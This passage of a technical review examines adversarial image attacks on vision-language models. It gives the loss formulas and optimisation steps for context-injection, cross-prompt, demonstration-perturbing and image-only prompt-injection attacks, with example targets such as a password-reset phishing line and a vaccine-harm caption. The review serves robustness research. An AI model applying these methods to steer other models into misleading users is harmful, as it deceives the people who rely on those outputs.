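# Using context to strengthen adversarial images against captioning and visual question answering models

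## How an adversarial image works and where context enters

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text and produces text. Two common uses are captioning, where the model describes a picture, and visual question answering (VQA), where it answers a question about one. An adversarial image contains small, computed pixel changes that are meant to make the model err and that a person may not see. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) changed a photograph of grazing horses by at most 1/255 of the pixel range, and OpenFlamingo, an open-source vision-language model, then described a giraffe trying to drink from a bucket.

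The model receives a prompt along with the image, and sometimes a few earlier images with their texts. Everything it receives before it answers is its context. Some researchers have found that attacks work better when they target the context as well as the answer, while others have found that context protects the model.

### From image and prompt to answer

The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) divides these models' work into encoding, fusion and output generation. An image encoder turns the pixels into vectors, a connecting module combines these with the text, and a language model writes the output.

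LLaVA, an open model that many attack studies use, has a very simple connecting module. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built it from a ready-made image encoder called CLIP and a language model called Vicuna. CLIP produces a set of image features $Z_v$, and a trained matrix $W$ converts them into vectors of the same length as those the language model uses for words:

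$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

The resulting vectors $H_v$ are the visual tokens. The language model processes them in one sequence with the prompt's tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, describes the same design with a small multi-layer network instead of the single matrix.

From this sequence the language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. For an image $x$, a prompt $p$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

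$$P(y \mid x, p) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, p)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer tokens that come before token $t$.

A language model of this type also computes next-token probabilities at every earlier position, including those that hold the image and the prompt, though these are ordinarily ignored. In *Enhancing Cross-Prompt Transferability in Vision-Language Models through Contextual Injection of Target Tokens*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) decoded these probabilities for a cat picture that an attacker had altered to pass as a dog. They found that the probabilities at the image and prompt positions still mostly favoured "cat".

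*BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) connects image and text differently, through a small network called a Q-Former between the encoder and the language model. The Q-Former uses 32 learned query vectors to extract information from the image features. Another layer converts the 32 results to the size of word vectors, and the model places them before the prompt. An image therefore takes up 32 positions whatever its resolution. BLIP-2 comes with two kinds of language model, and the difference matters for attacks on context. OPT processes the image, prompt and answer as one sequence and makes a prediction at every position, whereas FlanT5 processes the image and prompt in a separate encoder and predicts tokens only in the decoder that writes the answer. Yang and colleagues attacked the OPT version.

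Flamingo, which OpenFlamingo reproduces, adds cross-attention layers inside the language model that let each text position draw on the image features. *The BLA Benchmark* (2023) explains that the model accepts text interleaved with images. A marker shows where each image belongs, but the image features never occupy positions in the text. An attack on the predictions at visual-token positions therefore has no direct counterpart in this design. Yang and colleagues tested their attack on BLIP-2, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, which uses a Q-Former as BLIP-2 does.

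### Computing the pixel changes

In a targeted attack the attacker chooses a text, such as "Please reset your password", and alters the image until the model produces it. In an untargeted attack any wrong output will do. Both kinds search for a perturbation $\delta$, a set of numbers to add to the pixel values, within a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The expression on the left is the largest change to any single pixel value. Image files commonly store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 1/255 allows one step up or down and a budget of 16/255 allows sixteen, about 6% of the range. Budgets differ a good deal between studies. Schlarmann and Hein use 1/255 and 4/255 because they want changes that a viewer would miss. Yang and colleagues use 16/255 by default. *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial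 Attacks* (Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues, 2023) uses a normal setting of 8/255 and a strong one of 0.2, or 51/255, which makes the changes obvious. Success rates measured with such different budgets cannot be compared directly.

The attacker also needs a quantity to improve. For a target answer $\hat{y}$, the standard choice is the negative log-probability of that answer:

$$\min_{\delta} \; -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(\hat{y}_t \mid \hat{y}_{<t}, x+\delta, p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

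A target token adds 4.6 to this loss if the model gives it a probability of 1%, about 0.1 at 90%, and nothing at 100%. The sum covers only the answer's tokens, which makes this an output-only attack. The image and the prompt influence each term, but the sum excludes the model's predictions at their positions. For an untargeted attack, the attacker replaces $\hat{y}$ with a correct caption or answer and maximises the same loss.

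Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to solve this problem when the attacker has the model's weights. Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, build their attack on it. The basic loop has four steps:

1. Predict: run the model on the current image and prompt, and read off the probabilities of the target tokens.
2. Measure the loss: add up their negative logarithms.
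3. Move the pixels: compute the gradient, which shows for each pixel value whether an increase would raise or lower the loss, and shift every value by a small fixed step in the direction that lowers it.
4. Clip to the budget: cut back any change that exceeds $\varepsilon$, then return to step 1.

Steps 3 and 4 together, with step size $\alpha$ and loss $L$, read

$$x' \leftarrow \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x' - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'} L)\big)$$

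An untargeted attack moves the pixels the other way. In their normal setting, Cui and colleagues take 20 steps of 2/255 and limit each pixel's total change to 8/255. Four steps in one direction reach that limit, so without clipping, 20 steps could move a pixel five times as far as allowed.

The number of steps also matters. Schlarmann and Hein used APGD, a variant that adjusts its own step size, on 100 images from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. At a budget of 1/255, no targeted attack succeeded after 10 iterations, but the success rate was 56% after 500 and 83% after 5,000. Untargeted attacks seriously degraded the model's performance within the first 10 iterations. A targeted attack's failure in a short run may therefore be weak evidence of the model's resistance.

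### Who attacks, and with what access

The loop needs gradients, so the attacker must have the model's weights, which is called white-box access. Anyone has this access to an open-weight model. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and must either learn from repeated queries or build the image on another model and hope that it also works on the target. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume black-box access, 16 assume white-box access, 4 assume something in between, and 9 mix these assumptions. Most of the experiments on context in captioning and VQA assume white-box access. Cui and colleagues need only the image encoder's weights, because they leave the language model out of the computation.

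*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) uses "black-box" differently. Its black-box attacker has the model's architecture, weights and gradients but does not know what defence the user applies to the image before the model processes it. Under the usual definition, this attacker has white-box access to the model.

An attacker's constraints also depend on motive. A malicious user who wants forbidden output from a model supplies both the image and the prompt, and does not need to hide the perturbation. Schlarmann and Hein study a third party who posts an altered image that an honest user later gives to a model. This attacker has to keep the changes invisible and may not know what the user will ask.

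### How studies measure success

Attack success rate is the share of trials in which an attack succeeds, and each study sets its own criterion for success. Luo and colleagues count a targeted attack as successful only when the output matches the target text exactly. Schlarmann and Hein accept any output that contains the full target caption. Yang and colleagues report the percentage of prompts under which an image misleads the model. For untargeted attacks, Luo and colleagues count any output that differs from the model's output on the clean image. This criterion is lenient because a harmless rewording would meet it.

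The common measure for captions is CIDEr, which counts the word sequences a generated caption shares with captions written by people and gives less weight to sequences that appear in many captions. The lowest score is 0 and there is no fixed maximum. Good models exceed 100, and the best result on COCO when Schlarmann and Hein wrote was 155.1. As a reference for bad scores, they shuffled 1,000 correct captions at random and obtained an average of 3.01. OpenFlamingo without example images scored 84.01 on clean COCO images, 9.59 under untargeted attack at 1/255, and 1.69 at 4/255, which is lower than the average for shuffled captions.

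A low CIDEr score shows that a caption is wrong, but not that it matches the sentence the attacker intended. For targeted attacks, Schlarmann and Hein therefore add BLEU-4, which measures the overlap between output and target on a scale from 0 to 100. Cui and colleagues test captions by retrieval. They search a large pool of captions for the one closest to the model's caption and check whether it belongs to the right image. They also report relative drops, so LLaVA's fall from 36.58% to 13.1% on this test appears as a 64% loss, although the difference is 23.5 percentage points.

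VQA accuracy scores a model's short answer from 0 to 100 by comparing it with answers that people gave to the same question. Several answers may count as correct, which complicates untargeted attacks because a model pushed away from one correct answer may give another. Malik and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5 in two ways, both with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The first attack used a single correct answer as the reference and lowered accuracy on the VQAv2 dataset from 75.46 to 26.34. The second used several correct answers, then attacked the surviving images again at higher numerical precision, and lowered accuracy to 0. The accuracy that remained after the first attack was therefore not evidence that the model could resist attacks of this size.

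### Four things called context

Yang and colleagues use "context" to mean the model's internal predictions at the image and prompt positions while the attacker is building the image. Their Contextual-Injection Attack optimizes the image to make the target word more likely at those positions as well as in the answer. The attacker changes these predictions by adjusting the pixels, which requires the model's gradients. If the model's weights are public, a third party can prepare an image this way before posting it, without the user's involvement.

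The prompts that go into the loop are also context. Luo and colleagues compute the loss for several prompts $p_1, \ldots, p_k$ and minimise the sum:

$$\min_{\delta} \sum_{i=1}^{k} L\big(f(x+\delta, p_i), \hat{y}\big)$$

where $f$ is the model. The attacker chooses these prompts freely. The user later types a different one, and the image works only if it has cross-prompt transfer, the ability to mislead the model under prompts that played no part in its construction.

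In work on Flamingo-type models, context usually means demonstrations, which are example images with their texts, placed before the question to show the model the task. The image the user asks about is the query image. A prompt with no demonstrations is zero-shot, and prompts with two or four are two-shot and four-shot. A zero-shot prompt can still contain context, as Schlarmann and Hein's do, with text about hypothetical example images but no example images themselves. The developer of an application often controls the demonstrations, but an outsider could if the software draws them from a collection that others can add to. Schlarmann and Hein test one attacker who can alter only the query image and another who can also alter the demonstrations.

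Cui and colleagues use "context" to mean text supplied when the model is used, such as a background passage or a hint in the question. In one experiment, they changed only the prompt, adding a sentence that described the correct object. The user or the application's developer normally writes such text. A third party who posts an image may also write the words around it, which become context if the software passes them to the model.

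Published studies reach different conclusions about whether context strengthens or weakens adversarial images. Yang and colleagues report that an adversarial image misleads the model under more prompts when the attack also works on the image and prompt positions, and Schlarmann and Hein achieved more targeted successes at their smaller budget when they altered the demonstrations along with the query image. Cui and colleagues concluded that context weakens attacks, because models recovered much of their accuracy once the prompt described the object correctly. Malik and colleagues found that warnings about manipulated images, or added random text, helped an ordinary LLaVA only marginally against their stronger attack. The first two studies let the attacker alter part of the context, whereas Cui and colleagues added true text that the attacker had not prepared for. Their findings conflict only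 where an attacker prepares for the helpful text or where the text is false.

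## Putting the target into the image and text context

An image optimized to make a model answer "dog" under one prompt often produces "cat" under another. In June 2024, Yang and colleagues attributed this to attacks that target only the output, leaving "cat" in the model's predictions at the image and prompt positions. They designed the Contextual-Injection Attack to replace "cat" with "dog" at those positions.

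### Why a new prompt can undo the attack

Once the model is likely to answer "dog", the output-only loss is close to zero and further steps can barely reduce it. The visual tokens may still mostly resemble those of a cat, changed just enough to produce "dog" under the attacker's own prompt. Another question uses the visual tokens differently, so the same change may not be enough to mislead the model.

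Yang and colleagues support this account by measuring the target word's negative log-probability at each position in the sequence. The earlier type of attack changed this value only slightly at the image and prompt positions.

They also compared outputs with those of CroPA, an attack by Luo and colleagues that keeps adjusting its training prompts while it optimizes the image. One photograph showed a horse, and the target word was "poison". When asked to categorize the CroPA version, BLIP-2 still mentioned the horse, answering "the horse is eating the poison". The Contextual-Injection version produced only "poison". In another case, the target was "dog" and the prompt asked whether any bicycles were visible and, if not, what the image contained. BLIP-2 answered that there were no bicycles when shown the CroPA image, and that there was a dog when shown the Contextual-Injection image. These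 examples illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is, because the researchers picked them.

The model ordinarily discards its predictions at the image and prompt positions, but its answer still depends on the hidden states there, which are the vectors that each layer of the language model computes at each position. Later positions draw on these vectors through attention. To make "dog" probable at an image position, the perturbation has to change the hidden states there, and the answer to any later prompt will draw on the changed states. The proposed effect is therefore plausible but not guaranteed, since the changes that raise the probability of "dog" at an image position may not be the ones that matter for the next question.

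### Three losses in place of one

The attack divides the sequence into image, prompt and answer, and computes a loss for each part. If the image ends at position $v$, the prompt at position $t$ and the answer at position $n$, the losses are

$$L_v = -\log P(s^*_{1:v})$$

$$L_t = -\log P(s^*_{v+1:t} \mid s_{1:v})$$

$$L_o = -\log P(s^*_{t+1:n} \mid s_{1:t})$$

Here $s$ stands for the tokens in the sequence and $s^*$ for the tokens the attacker wants the model to predict.

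The image loss $L_v$ uses the target word. If the target is "dog", the loss falls as "dog" becomes more probable at each visual position (BLIP-2 has 32). The prompt loss $L_t$ instead uses a short false description, such as "This image shows a dog". The answer loss $L_o$ is the usual output-only loss.

Yang and colleagues computed the prompt loss using padding made of meaningless characters such as "@", which presumably keeps the result from depending on one particular question. The attacker still changes only the pixels. The false description is a target for the model's predictions, and the user never has to type it.

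Two weights, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, combine the losses:

$$L_{\text{total}} = \alpha\big(\beta L_v + (1-\beta)L_t\big) + (1-\alpha)L_o$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets the context's share of the total loss, and $\beta$ divides that share between image and prompt. With $\alpha = 0$, the formula reduces to an output-only attack. Yang and colleagues set both weights to 0.6. The image loss therefore has a weight of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, the prompt loss 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the answer loss 0.40.

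Suppose that at some point in the optimization the three losses are 3, 2 and 1. For a single target token, these values correspond to probabilities of about 5%, 14% and 37%. The total is

$$0.36 \times 3 + 0.24 \times 2 + 0.40 \times 1 = 1.96$$

More than half of this total comes from the image positions. Reducing the answer loss to zero would lower the total by 0.40, while reducing the image loss from 3 to 1 would lower it by 0.72. An output-only attack would have a loss of 1 on the same image, and an improvement at the image positions would count only if it also changed the answer.

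The rest of the procedure is ordinary projected gradient descent on the total loss, starting with no perturbation. Yang and colleagues chose the two weights using trials of up to 600 steps with "dog" as the target. Since "dog" is also a target in their main experiment, the result for that word is not fully independent of the tuning.

### The 2024 results

The main experiment used three open models from 2023: BLIP-2 with a 2.7-billion-parameter OPT language model, and the 7-billion-parameter versions of InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5. The perturbation budget was 16/255, and each attack ran for up to 2,000 steps. The photographs came from a visual question answering dataset, and the test prompts came from Luo and colleagues. They included questions about categories ("What category best describes this image?"), requests for captions ("Create a headline for this image") and questions about details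 ("How many animals are present in the image?").

Yang and colleagues tried 21 target words. Seven were common words, most of them for things a photograph can show, such as "fish" and "flower". Another seven were words for harmful things, such as "bomb" and "virus". They called the remaining seven emotional words, though the group includes "yes", "no" and "unknown". Besides CroPA, they ran an attack that optimizes the image under one prompt and another that uses several fixed prompts. On BLIP-2, the attacks had these success rates, where 1 would mean success under every prompt:

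| Attack on BLIP-2 | Classification | Captioning | Question answering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 0.517 | 0.389 | 0.205 | 0.370 |
| Several prompts | 0.610 | 0.518 | 0.285 | 0.471 |
| CroPA | 0.830 | 0.717 | 0.478 | 0.675 |
| Contextual-Injection Attack | 0.930 | 0.856 | 0.719 | 0.835 |

Question answering was the hardest task for every attack, probably in part because many of the questions need a number or a yes or no, so "dog" is a strange answer even when the picture shows a dog. The new attack also gained most over CroPA on this task, by 0.241, compared with 0.139 for captioning and 0.100 for classification. This is roughly what we would expect from Yang and colleagues' explanation. A classification prompt is about the main subject, which is close to what an output-only attack already optimizes, while a question about cutlery or textures gives the original image's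 content more chance to reappear in the answer.

The Contextual-Injection Attack also beat CroPA on the other two models, although both attacks did worse there. It reached 0.624 on InstructBLIP, against 0.405 for CroPA, and 0.591 on LLaVA-1.5, against 0.339. These experiments test transfer across prompts within one model. The attacker always had the weights of the model under attack, so the figures do not show whether an image built on BLIP-2 would mislead LLaVA.

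A smaller perturbation budget weakened the attack on BLIP-2, but its success rate stayed well above those of the weaker baselines. The overall rate was 0.745 at 8/255, 0.835 at 16/255 and 0.946 at 32/255. Even at 8/255, it was higher than the 0.675 that CroPA reached at 16/255 in the main comparison. The rate for question answering rose the most, from 0.623 at 8/255 to 0.892 at 32/255.

The padding character also made a noticeable difference. The main results use "@", but Yang and colleagues tried seven characters, and overall success on BLIP-2 ranged from 0.820 with "+" to 0.891 with "!". They also varied the position of "@", and the rate was 0.792 when it came before the text, 0.849 after it and 0.879 within it. The argument about cats and dogs gives no reason to expect a punctuation mark to matter this much, and the experiments do not explain it. Every variant had a higher success rate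 than CroPA, so the advantage does not depend on one particular character.

### Which target words work

Success depended heavily on the target word. The following table gives CroPA's success rate first in each cell and the Contextual-Injection Attack's second:

| Target words | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 0.822 / 0.925 | 0.540 / 0.688 | 0.529 / 0.786 |
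| Harmful objects | 0.676 / 0.846 | 0.426 / 0.622 | 0.220 / 0.559 |
| Emotional words | 0.527 / 0.734 | 0.250 / 0.563 | 0.269 / 0.426 |
| All words | 0.675 / 0.835 | 0.405 / 0.624 | 0.339 / 0.591 |

Yang and colleagues' LLaVA results for the attack with several fixed prompts are inconsistent. They report 0.677 on common objects, 0.211 on emotional words, 0.078 on harmful objects and 0.263 overall, but three groups of seven words with those rates would average 0.322. At least one of the figures must be wrong, so the 0.677, which would put this simple method ahead of CroPA on common objects, needs caution.

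Yang and colleagues suggest that common words do best because the models saw them most often in training, that safety training may block harmful words, and that emotional words are hard to represent in an image. The results for individual words fit these explanations only loosely. On BLIP-2, "yes" (0.891) and "no" (0.935), which a photograph can't show, both scored higher than "green" (0.843) and "human" (0.884).

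The Contextual-Injection Attack had a lower overall rate than CroPA on only one of the 21 words, "bad", where it reached 0.370 against CroPA's 0.625. Its rate for "bad" in question answering was only 0.164. Mixing "@" characters into the text raised the overall rate to 0.553, which was still below CroPA's. The word's frequency and abstractness cannot fully explain the poor result, because "good" is similarly frequent and abstract and reached 0.867.

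Later work casts some doubt on the general pattern. *Revisiting CroPA* (2025), a reproducibility study, confirmed that CroPA transfers across prompts better than the older baselines, but found that its transfer did not depend on the target text's meaning or word frequency. In the runs by Yang and colleagues, CroPA's success rate on BLIP-2 was 0.822 for common objects but 0.527 for emotional words. These results conflict only on CroPA, so the reproduction does not settle whether the Contextual-Injection Attack depends on the type of word.

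The baseline has also improved since 2024. *CroPA++* reports that cross-prompt attacks depend on how the perturbation is initialized, transfer poorly to other images and need a lot of computation. One of its remedies is a starting perturbation based on semantic alignment, whereas the Contextual-Injection Attack starts from zero. Yang and colleagues reported margins over the original CroPA on models from 2023. Those margins are good evidence that the added losses helped in that setting, but weak evidence of how much they would help against a stronger baseline or on a newer model.

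### Guessing the instruction

Other attacks use text in the optimization without access to the whole model. *InstructTA* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker knows which image encoder the victim model uses but has neither its language model nor the user's prompt. The paper argues that companies often disclose the encoder but keep the language model and prompts private. The attack guesses the missing prompt.

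The attacker starts with the response they want the model to give. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, turns this text into a target picture, and GPT-4 infers an instruction that the text would naturally answer. GPT-4 then rephrases the instruction nine times, making ten versions. In one example, the inferred instruction was to describe what the picture showed "related to food", while the real instruction was to list the essential components of the image.

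The guessed instructions matter because of the Q-Former in InstructBLIP, which extracts different image features depending on the instruction. The attacker uses this Q-Former and its image encoder as a surrogate, that is, a stand-in for the victim. At each step the attack picks two instructions $p_i$ and $p_j$ at random from the set and reduces the distance between the features of the altered image $x'$ and the target picture $\hat{x}$:

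$$\min_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{i,j} \, \| M(x', p_i) - M(\hat{x}, p_j) \|_2^2$$

where $M$ is the surrogate. A second term matches the image directly with the target text, using an older encoder-only method called MF-it. Unlike the Contextual-Injection Attack, this procedure never computes what a language model would predict at any position. The text affects the image features and goes no further.

Wang and colleagues attacked 1,000 images with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 100 steps, then asked GPT-4 whether the victim model's response described the same things as the target text. InstructTA had the highest success rate on all six models. It succeeded on 51.9% of the images with BLIP-2, compared with 41.4% for the best baseline. Its rate was 30.0% on InstructBLIP, 16.4% on MiniGPT-4 and 10.3% on CogVLM, but 4.1% on LLaVA-1.5 and 3.7% on Otter. Its three highest rates were on the models that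 share the surrogate's image encoder.

Rephrasing helped a lot when the attack relied only on the guessed instructions, but hardly at all once the MF-it term also matched the image with the target text. With MF-it, the success rate on BLIP-2 was 50.4% with one instruction, 51.9% with ten and 52.9% with fifty. Without MF-it, removing the rephrased instructions lowered the rate from 47.2% to 32.4%.

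The test of transfer was also narrow, because all 11 real instructions ask for a description or interpretation of the picture, such as "What is taking place in this scenario?" or "What does this picture represent?" When Wang and colleagues shuffled the instructions among the images, InstructTA's success on BLIP-2 rose slightly, to 56.1%. This shows that the attack can still work when the request for a description is worded differently. The test did not include questions about a single detail, on which the attacks in the 2024 experiment worked least well.

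The attack can also fail when the target picture doesn't match the target text. In one such failure on LLaVA-1.5, the target text mentioned two giraffes, a man and a woman, but Stable Diffusion generated three giraffes and one man. Because the optimization used this inaccurate picture as its target, the altered image made the model mention giraffes but not the complete scene.

### Updating the caption at every step

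Xie, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Attack*, published at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025, go a step further with text that changes during the optimization. Their attacker has no access to the victim model at all. The surrogate is CLIP, whose image and text encoders place pictures and sentences in a shared space. At each step a small public captioning model describes the current altered image, and the attack combines the embeddings of the image and this new caption:

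$$F = a \, E_v(x') + (1-a) \, E_t(c')$$

Here $E_v$ and $E_t$ are the image and text encoders, $c'$ is the current caption, and $a$ is the weight on the image. The attack then changes the pixels to make $F$ more similar to the same combination for a target picture and its caption, and less similar to the combination for the original. In one published sequence, the caption initially describes a bird in a park and ends up describing two boys playing baseball.

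The attacker uses the caption model to check what the image resembles as the attack proceeds. Its captions are ordinary text, so the gradient reaches the pixels only through the image encoder. The new text changes the starting point of the next step, but the attacker cannot tell from the text alone which pixels to change.

Xie and colleagues altered ImageNet photographs within a budget of 8/255 over 100 steps, with captions from COCO as targets. They tested five victim models and had GPT-4 score each response: 1 if it matched the target, 0.5 if it matched neither the target nor the original, and 0 if the attack failed. Their "targeted" success rate is the average of these scores. It therefore counts two wrong but untargeted captions as one success. A second rate counts every response that the attack pushed away from the original, on target or not. From the two published rates one can work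 out how often the response actually matched the target:

| Victim model | Published targeted rate | Any wrong response | Full matches (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViECap | 98.4% | 99.5% | 97.3% |
| Unidiffuser | 94.2% | 98.9% | 89.5% |
| SmallCap | 56.8% | 66.5% | 47.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 14.5% | 28.4% | 0.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 12.3% | 24.3% | 0.3% |

The last column is twice the first rate minus the second. On ViECap and Unidiffuser, the attack usually produced the chosen caption or something close to it, and on SmallCap it did so in just under half of cases. On LLaVA, it produced a wrong description in about a quarter of cases and the chosen one almost never, so "14.5% targeted success" is misleading. It still beat the other attacks there, none of which reached 4% even with half credit. Xie and colleagues note that large models are much easier to mislead than to steer.

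The step-by-step captions account for a small part of the gain. On Unidiffuser, the baseline attack that matches image features had a targeted rate of 90.0%. Combining image and text embeddings raised this to 90.6%, and updating the caption at each step raised it to 91.7%. Also pushing away from the original brought it to 94.2%. The best weight on the image depended on the victim model, ranging from 0.1 on ViECap to 0.7 on SmallCap, so an attacker with no access to that model could not tune the weight in advance.

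For question answering, Xie and colleagues present two conversations in which their attack succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA. In one, the original photograph shows part of a large marine animal. After the attack, the model identified it as a cat, and still did when asked whether it could be a marine creature. The 2024 attack sought this kind of persistence across prompts, but two chosen examples cannot show how often it happens.

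### Disrupting the image features that the question selects

*QAVA* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, April 2025), a successor, gives clearer evidence on unknown questions, though for untargeted attacks. It starts from the same problem as the 2024 work, that an image that makes the model answer one question wrongly may leave its other answers unchanged. The attack feeds the model random questions unrelated to the picture and alters the image so that the Q-Former's output differs as much as possible from its output for the clean image under the same question. In InstructBLIP, this output depends on both the image and the question, and the language model receives it instead of the raw image features.

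InstructBLIP scored 78.00 on 32 clean images with 50 questions each. The attacks used a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps. With 25 random questions, the usual loss on the answer lowered the score to 54.53, and a loss on the Q-Former's output lowered it to 44.07. When the attacker knew all 50 test questions in advance and used the answer loss, the score was 42.41. Moving the loss from the answer to the Q-Former's output therefore made up for most of the disadvantage of not knowing the questions.

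The number of questions mattered little with this loss. A single random question lowered the score to 45.70, compared with 62.81 for the answer loss with one question. Varied prompts helped the answer loss considerably, but damage to the Q-Former's output carried over to other questions with little need for them. This result, obtained without any target word in the context, supports the idea that attacks generalize better when they change what the language model receives.

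The model may still have had some useful visual information after the attack. It scored 73.32 on yes-or-no questions, down from 94.29, though a model can often get these right by guessing. On questions outside the yes-or-no and number categories, its score fell from 66.98 to 20.15. Zhang and colleagues also report that the attack transfers from question answering to captioning, but their method does not let the attacker choose what the wrong answer will be.

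### Changing how the model reads the prompt

*A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) returns to targeted output with a method called CrossMPI. The paper comes from a different group than the Contextual-Injection Attack. In a prompt injection, an attacker gets a model to carry out a task other than the one the user set. CrossMPI attempts this by changing only the image's pixels, leaving the user's text unchanged.

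The attacker chooses a target picture and a target question, such as a picture of a sheep with "What is the animal in the picture?" One loss makes the target answer more probable, as in an output-only attack. The other compares hidden states. It reduces the difference between the states that the altered image $x'$ produces with the user's prompt $p$ and those that the target picture $\hat{x}$ produces with the target question $\hat{p}$:

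$$L_{\text{fuse}} = \sum_{l \in S} \| H^{(l)}(p, x') - H^{(l)}(\hat{p}, \hat{x}) \|_2^2$$

where $H^{(l)}$ denotes the hidden states at layer $l$ and $S$ is a small set of layers. If the two sets of states become similar enough, the model should continue as though it had received the attacker's question and picture. A further term suppresses fine-grained noise, and the attack averages the losses over the image and five modified copies, including rotated and blurred ones.

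To choose the layers, Hao Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hidden states at each layer to recognize the animal in an image. They then changed the prompt's wording or its task. In one version of MiniGPT-4, rewording the prompt hardly affected the classifiers at layers 13 to 15, but asking about a plant instead of an animal lowered their accuracy by about 25%. Yang and colleagues inferred that the model combines the picture with the meaning of the prompt in these middle layers.

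CrossMPI also gives pixels near the main subject a larger budget than pixels in the background. The budget averages 16/255, so some pixels can change by more. This constraint is slightly looser than the one in the 2024 experiments, where 16/255 was the limit for every pixel.

The researchers built the images on open models and tested them on six victim models across three datasets, using 500 images from each. CrossMPI's average success rate was 66.36%, against 40.73% for the best of the four baselines. On COCO, it exceeded 90% for BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, BLIVA and one version of MiniGPT-4. On Qwen2.5-VL, the newest of the six, it was 12.75% on COCO, 20.59% on TextVQA and 29.41% on ImageNet. One baseline outperformed CrossMPI on Qwen2.5-VL with ImageNet, reaching 56.36%.

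The average also somewhat favours the attack because it uses the best source model for each victim. An attacker who could not test the victim beforehand would have to guess which source to use, and the choice can matter. On TextVQA, images built on the older Qwen2-VL succeeded on Qwen2.5-VL about twice as often as images built on MiniGPT-4 or InstructBLIP.

It is less clear that CrossMPI changes how the model understands the prompt. If the user asks about an object and the model replies with "sheep", it may have answered the attacker's question, or it may have answered the user's question but misidentified the object. The success rate does not distinguish between these possibilities. The main ablations keep both the answer loss and the hidden-state loss, so they do not show how much the hidden-state loss adds. They do compare layers, but the differences are modest. On one MiniGPT-4 version,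 the success rate was 90.16% with the middle layers, 89.20% with the early layers and 87.25% with the final layers.

CrossMPI also assumes that the attacker knows the user's prompt when building the image. Its transfer results are for other models given that same prompt, whereas the Contextual-Injection Attack was designed to work with other prompts on a known model. An attack that transfers across models may not transfer across prompts, or the reverse, and an outsider who posts a picture for strangers to use would often need both kinds of transfer.

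## Attacking the demonstrations as well as the query image

Demonstrations can make a model better at its task. When Schlarmann and Hein tested OpenFlamingo on clean COCO photographs, four demonstrations raised its caption score from 84.01 to 94.56 CIDEr. An attacker who can alter the demonstrations therefore has a second way to influence the model's answer, besides altering the query image.

### Perturbing every image in the prompt

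Schlarmann and Hein's 2023 attack gives the query image $q$ a perturbation $\delta_q$ and the demonstration images $c$ a separate perturbation $\delta_c$. If $z$ is the text that accompanies the demonstrations and $\hat{y}$ is the sentence the attacker wants, the targeted attack solves

$$\min_{\delta_q,\,\delta_c} \; -\sum_{l=1}^{m} \log p(\hat{y}_l \mid \hat{y}_{<l}, z, q+\delta_q, c+\delta_c)$$

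$$\text{subject to} \quad \|\delta_q\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_q, \quad \|\delta_c\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_c$$

With $\varepsilon_c = 0$, the attacker can change only the query image, like a stranger who posts a picture online. With $\varepsilon_c = \varepsilon_q$, the attacker can change every image in the prompt by the same amount. Neither attacker changes the text, and the second attack is still output-only.

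The experiments used OpenFlamingo-9B, which combines a CLIP image encoder with a 7-billion-parameter language model called MPT-7B. Each attack ran for 500 steps of APGD, the most the researchers could afford. The targeted attacks on COCO images had these success rates:

| Target sentence | Budget | Zero-shot | Four-shot, query image only | Four-shot, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Please reset your password" | 1/255 | 51.66% | 53.20% | 86.00% |
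| "Please reset your password" | 4/255 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" | 1/255 | 4.0% | 4.3% | 23.2% |
| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" | 4/255 | 83.8% | 89.3% | 100% |

At 1/255, four clean demonstrations did not protect the model from a perturbed query image. The success rate for the password sentence rose by 1.5 points, which is small enough to be chance. Perturbing the demonstrations as well added another 32.8 points.

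The vaccination sentence was much harder to produce. Perturbing all the images instead of only the query image raised the success rate more than fivefold, but the attack still failed in about three cases out of four. Some of the failed outputs were probably close to the target, because the BLEU-4 overlap between output and target rose from 11.33 to 37.50.

These results show that access to the demonstrations helps an attacker with a tight budget, though that attacker can also change the pixels of five images instead of one. Schlarmann and Hein compared the two attackers only at 500 steps, which may exaggerate the benefit. Zero-shot success kept rising well beyond 500 steps in the researchers' test of run length, so an attacker limited to the query image might partly catch up by running the attack for longer.

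### Where the advantage disappears

At a budget of 4/255, the password sentence appeared in every output whichever images the attacker changed, so attacking the demonstrations as well could not raise its rate. For the vaccination sentence, doing so raised the rate from 89.3% to 100%. Whether attacking the query image alone is enough therefore depends on both the budget and the target sentence.

Untargeted attacks reached that point even at the smaller budget. The scores below are CIDEr for the captioning datasets (COCO and Flickr30k) and accuracy for the question-answering datasets (OK-VQA and VizWiz). Lower scores mean a more damaging attack.

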